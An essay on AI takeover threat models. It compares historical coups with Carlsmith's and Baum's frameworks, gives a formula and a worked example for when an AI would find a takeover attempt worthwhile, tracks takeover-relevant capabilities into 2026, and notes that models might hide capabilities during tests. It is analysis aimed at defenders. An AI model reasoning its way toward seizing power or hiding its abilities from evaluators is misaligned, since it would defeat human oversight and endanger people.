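A takeover by AI could be hard to tell apart from a takeover by a person using AI. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that if AI systems captured a country and handed it to the person who had asked for it, this would be evidence that they were obedient. Another answered that a person attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI with enormous power and could not easily use people to keep it under control.

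Mir Jafar's reign supports the second reader's view. The East India Company gave him the throne of Bengal, but he depended on its army, and the Company replaced him three years later. A ruler whose army and civil service ran on AI would be at least as dependent, and an AI with its own aims could wait before replacing that ruler.

### What counts as trying to take over

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts an AI as trying to take over the world only if it actively chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help lead to takeover. The AI must therefore be able to compare plans and act on that comparison in the case at hand. It must also consider a takeover plan and stick to the plan it chooses. And it must care about some outcome in the world that is far enough in the future for a takeover to succeed and be useful.

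A model can write a plan without meeting this condition. In a later essay, Carlsmith gives the example of a language model that produces a decent business plan on request without choosing its words by predicting their effects and comparing them with the alternatives. Similarly, a model that reproduced the CIA's plan for Iran would not be trying to overthrow anyone, though a person might use the text. But Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, already satisfy many of the conditions.

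An AI could satisfy the main condition by copying a template, because the condition concerns why the AI chooses a plan, not where the plan came from. It would only have to predict that what worked before would work again. This is much easier than working out a new chain of steps, though Yoon's failure shows that the prediction can be badly wrong.

Trial and feedback can also meet the condition if the aim is fixed. If Elliott is right, Cortés wanted from the start to bring Moctezuma under the Spanish crown, and "march inland and look for allies" was a rough plan for doing so. The East India Company, by contrast, gained Bengal largely through steps its employees took for other reasons. An AI could likewise gather resources one task at a time without ever trying to take over. Carlsmith allows for such a beginning but expects the AI to aim directly at takeover at some point. Clive did something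 similar when he set out in 1765 to take everything for the Company.

The no-precedent claim therefore covers only part of the danger. If control can pass to AI systems without anyone planning it, this could happen even if those systems are unable to plan a takeover.

An AI that could attempt a takeover might also have good reasons not to. Carlsmith compares the best takeover plan with the best alternative. One can write the comparison as a formula, in which *p* is the chance of success, *A* the value of having taken over, *I* the AI's aversion to what it would have to do on the way, *F* how bad failure would be, and *S* the value of the best alternative. The attempt is worthwhile if

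*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *I* is 10, *F* is 50 and *S* is 40. The AI should then try only if its chance of success is above 64%. If people made the alternative twice as attractive, it would need a chance above 93%.

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting AI takeover assumes that the AI could succeed very easily and in many ways. Such an AI could ignore the consequences of failure and choose a route that avoided whatever it was averse to. Few people in the historical cases were in that position. Cortés took a great risk, but he was in debt and had defied Velázquez, so his alternative was bad.

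### Baum's assessment and what has changed

In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) compared the capabilities that language models could have with seven characteristics that earlier writers had linked to takeover. The first six are capabilities and the seventh is having dangerous goals. In his simplified model, the risk is the probability that an AI is able to take over, multiplied by the probability that it would then do so with catastrophic results.

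| Characteristic | Baum's view of models in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own abilities | Demonstrated only in narrow areas | AI writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research |
| Strategizing | Poor even at basic planning | Much better at long tasks, with little evidence against determined opponents |
| Social manipulation | Substantial promise, with flaws | More persuasive than experts when the stakes are low |
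| Hacking | A tool for human hackers | A large jump in 2026 |
| Technology research | A tool for human scientists | Proofs of famous conjectures, though most laboratory work still needs people |
| Economic productivity | Promising, but loss-making | More than a billion users, in economies that still depend on people |
| Dangerous goals | Uncertain | Still uncertain |

Baum concluded that the models of the time were unlikely, perhaps very unlikely, to be able to take over, mainly because they were bad at strategizing, which he considered arguably the most important capability. GPT-4, for example, had struggled to write sentences that still made sense with the words in reverse order.

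That reason is now out of date. Models often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires a good deal of planning. But there is less evidence of such planning from games with opponents.

Baum wrote that he would be much more concerned about self-improvement if existing language models were doing most of the cutting-edge work on new ones. Having language models write most of the code falls slightly short of that, because people still choose many of the research questions, but it is far closer than anything he described.

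In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in exploiting software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026) points out that the restriction created a different risk by letting a few private actors decide who had access to the model and who could prepare for it. Davidson and his co-authors warn about this kind of exclusive access. The restricted access lasted about two months, until Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use with extra safeguards. However, the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released.

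Goals are the hardest characteristic to assess. Baum treated a language model's goal as picking the best next token, and thought that a model with no understanding of the wider world might never consider escaping its limits. Companies now also train models by rewarding successful results, which brings the models closer to having goals about outcomes in Carlsmith's sense but does not mean that they seek power.

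Baum advised governments to watch for warning signs in the form of changes in these characteristics, and to be ready to act more aggressively if they saw any. By that standard, several warning signs have appeared.

### What written history leaves out

A language model learns most of its history from text, and winners wrote or shaped much of that text, as Cortés did with his letters to the king. A model that took such accounts at face value would overestimate how well long plans work and underestimate how much allies with their own aims contribute.

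Many failures are also missing from the record. Suppose that 20 out of 100 attempts succeed, and that nine in ten successes but only one in ten failures are recorded. The record then contains 18 successes and 8 failures, which suggests a success rate of 69% when the true rate is 20%. An AI that relied on this record and needed a 64% chance of success, as in the example above, would go ahead and probably fail. This bias makes an AI more likely to attempt a takeover but lowers the chance that the attempt succeeds. The lower chance of success is not very reassuring, because a failed attempt can still do great harm.

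The same training data also includes corrections to this bias, such as Restall's criticism of the Cortés legend and many explanations of why one should not study only winners. For recent cases, the bias may even be toward failures. South Korean courts took detailed testimony from the people who carried out Yoon's orders, while successful plotters seldom have to testify.

Some skills never get written down because the people who have them cannot fully explain them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Wilber's history of the 1953 coup describes how the CIA's planners recruited Iranian officers, but a reader could not learn from it how to recognise an officer who will turn back when he sees a tank, which the planners themselves could not always do. If Kokotajlo is right in guessing that the conquistadors won through experience, this kind of skill probably matters a great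 deal.

It is unclear how much this absence holds a language model back. Models already persuade people better than experts do in some tests, so they must have picked up some social skill from text, people's ratings of their answers, or both. But deciding whether to trust a general with one's life is a different task, and models have had little practice at it.

### What defenders can learn

Defenders can study the same precedents as attackers, and the more closely a plan follows precedent, the easier it is for them to recognise. Some rulers have long guarded against coups by splitting their forces into rival units. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage to do this even though the army may retaliate, and argues that timing is essential.

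A government could apply the same idea to AI by using systems from several developers. Carlsmith notes that an AI asked for help by another company's AI would be more likely to stay on the side of people if the two companies had trained their systems in notably different ways. But he expects systems built with similar techniques to share some faults. Two models from different companies might therefore be less independent than two regiments with different commanders.

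Developers can test a model in thousands of simulated situations to see whether it tries to seize power. No king could test his captains this way, and Velázquez could not test Cortés before giving him a fleet. The results are reliable only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and Baum mentions that models might deliberately hide what they can do.

In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, drew on the long history of thinking about checks and balances. She favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, so that none could easily outmanoeuvre the others. She also warns that power could become concentrated gradually, without anything that looks like a coup. South Korea's lawmakers knew when to rush to the Assembly because Yoon had announced martial law on television. A gradual shift would give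 no such signal, and people who had prepared only for coups might notice it too late.
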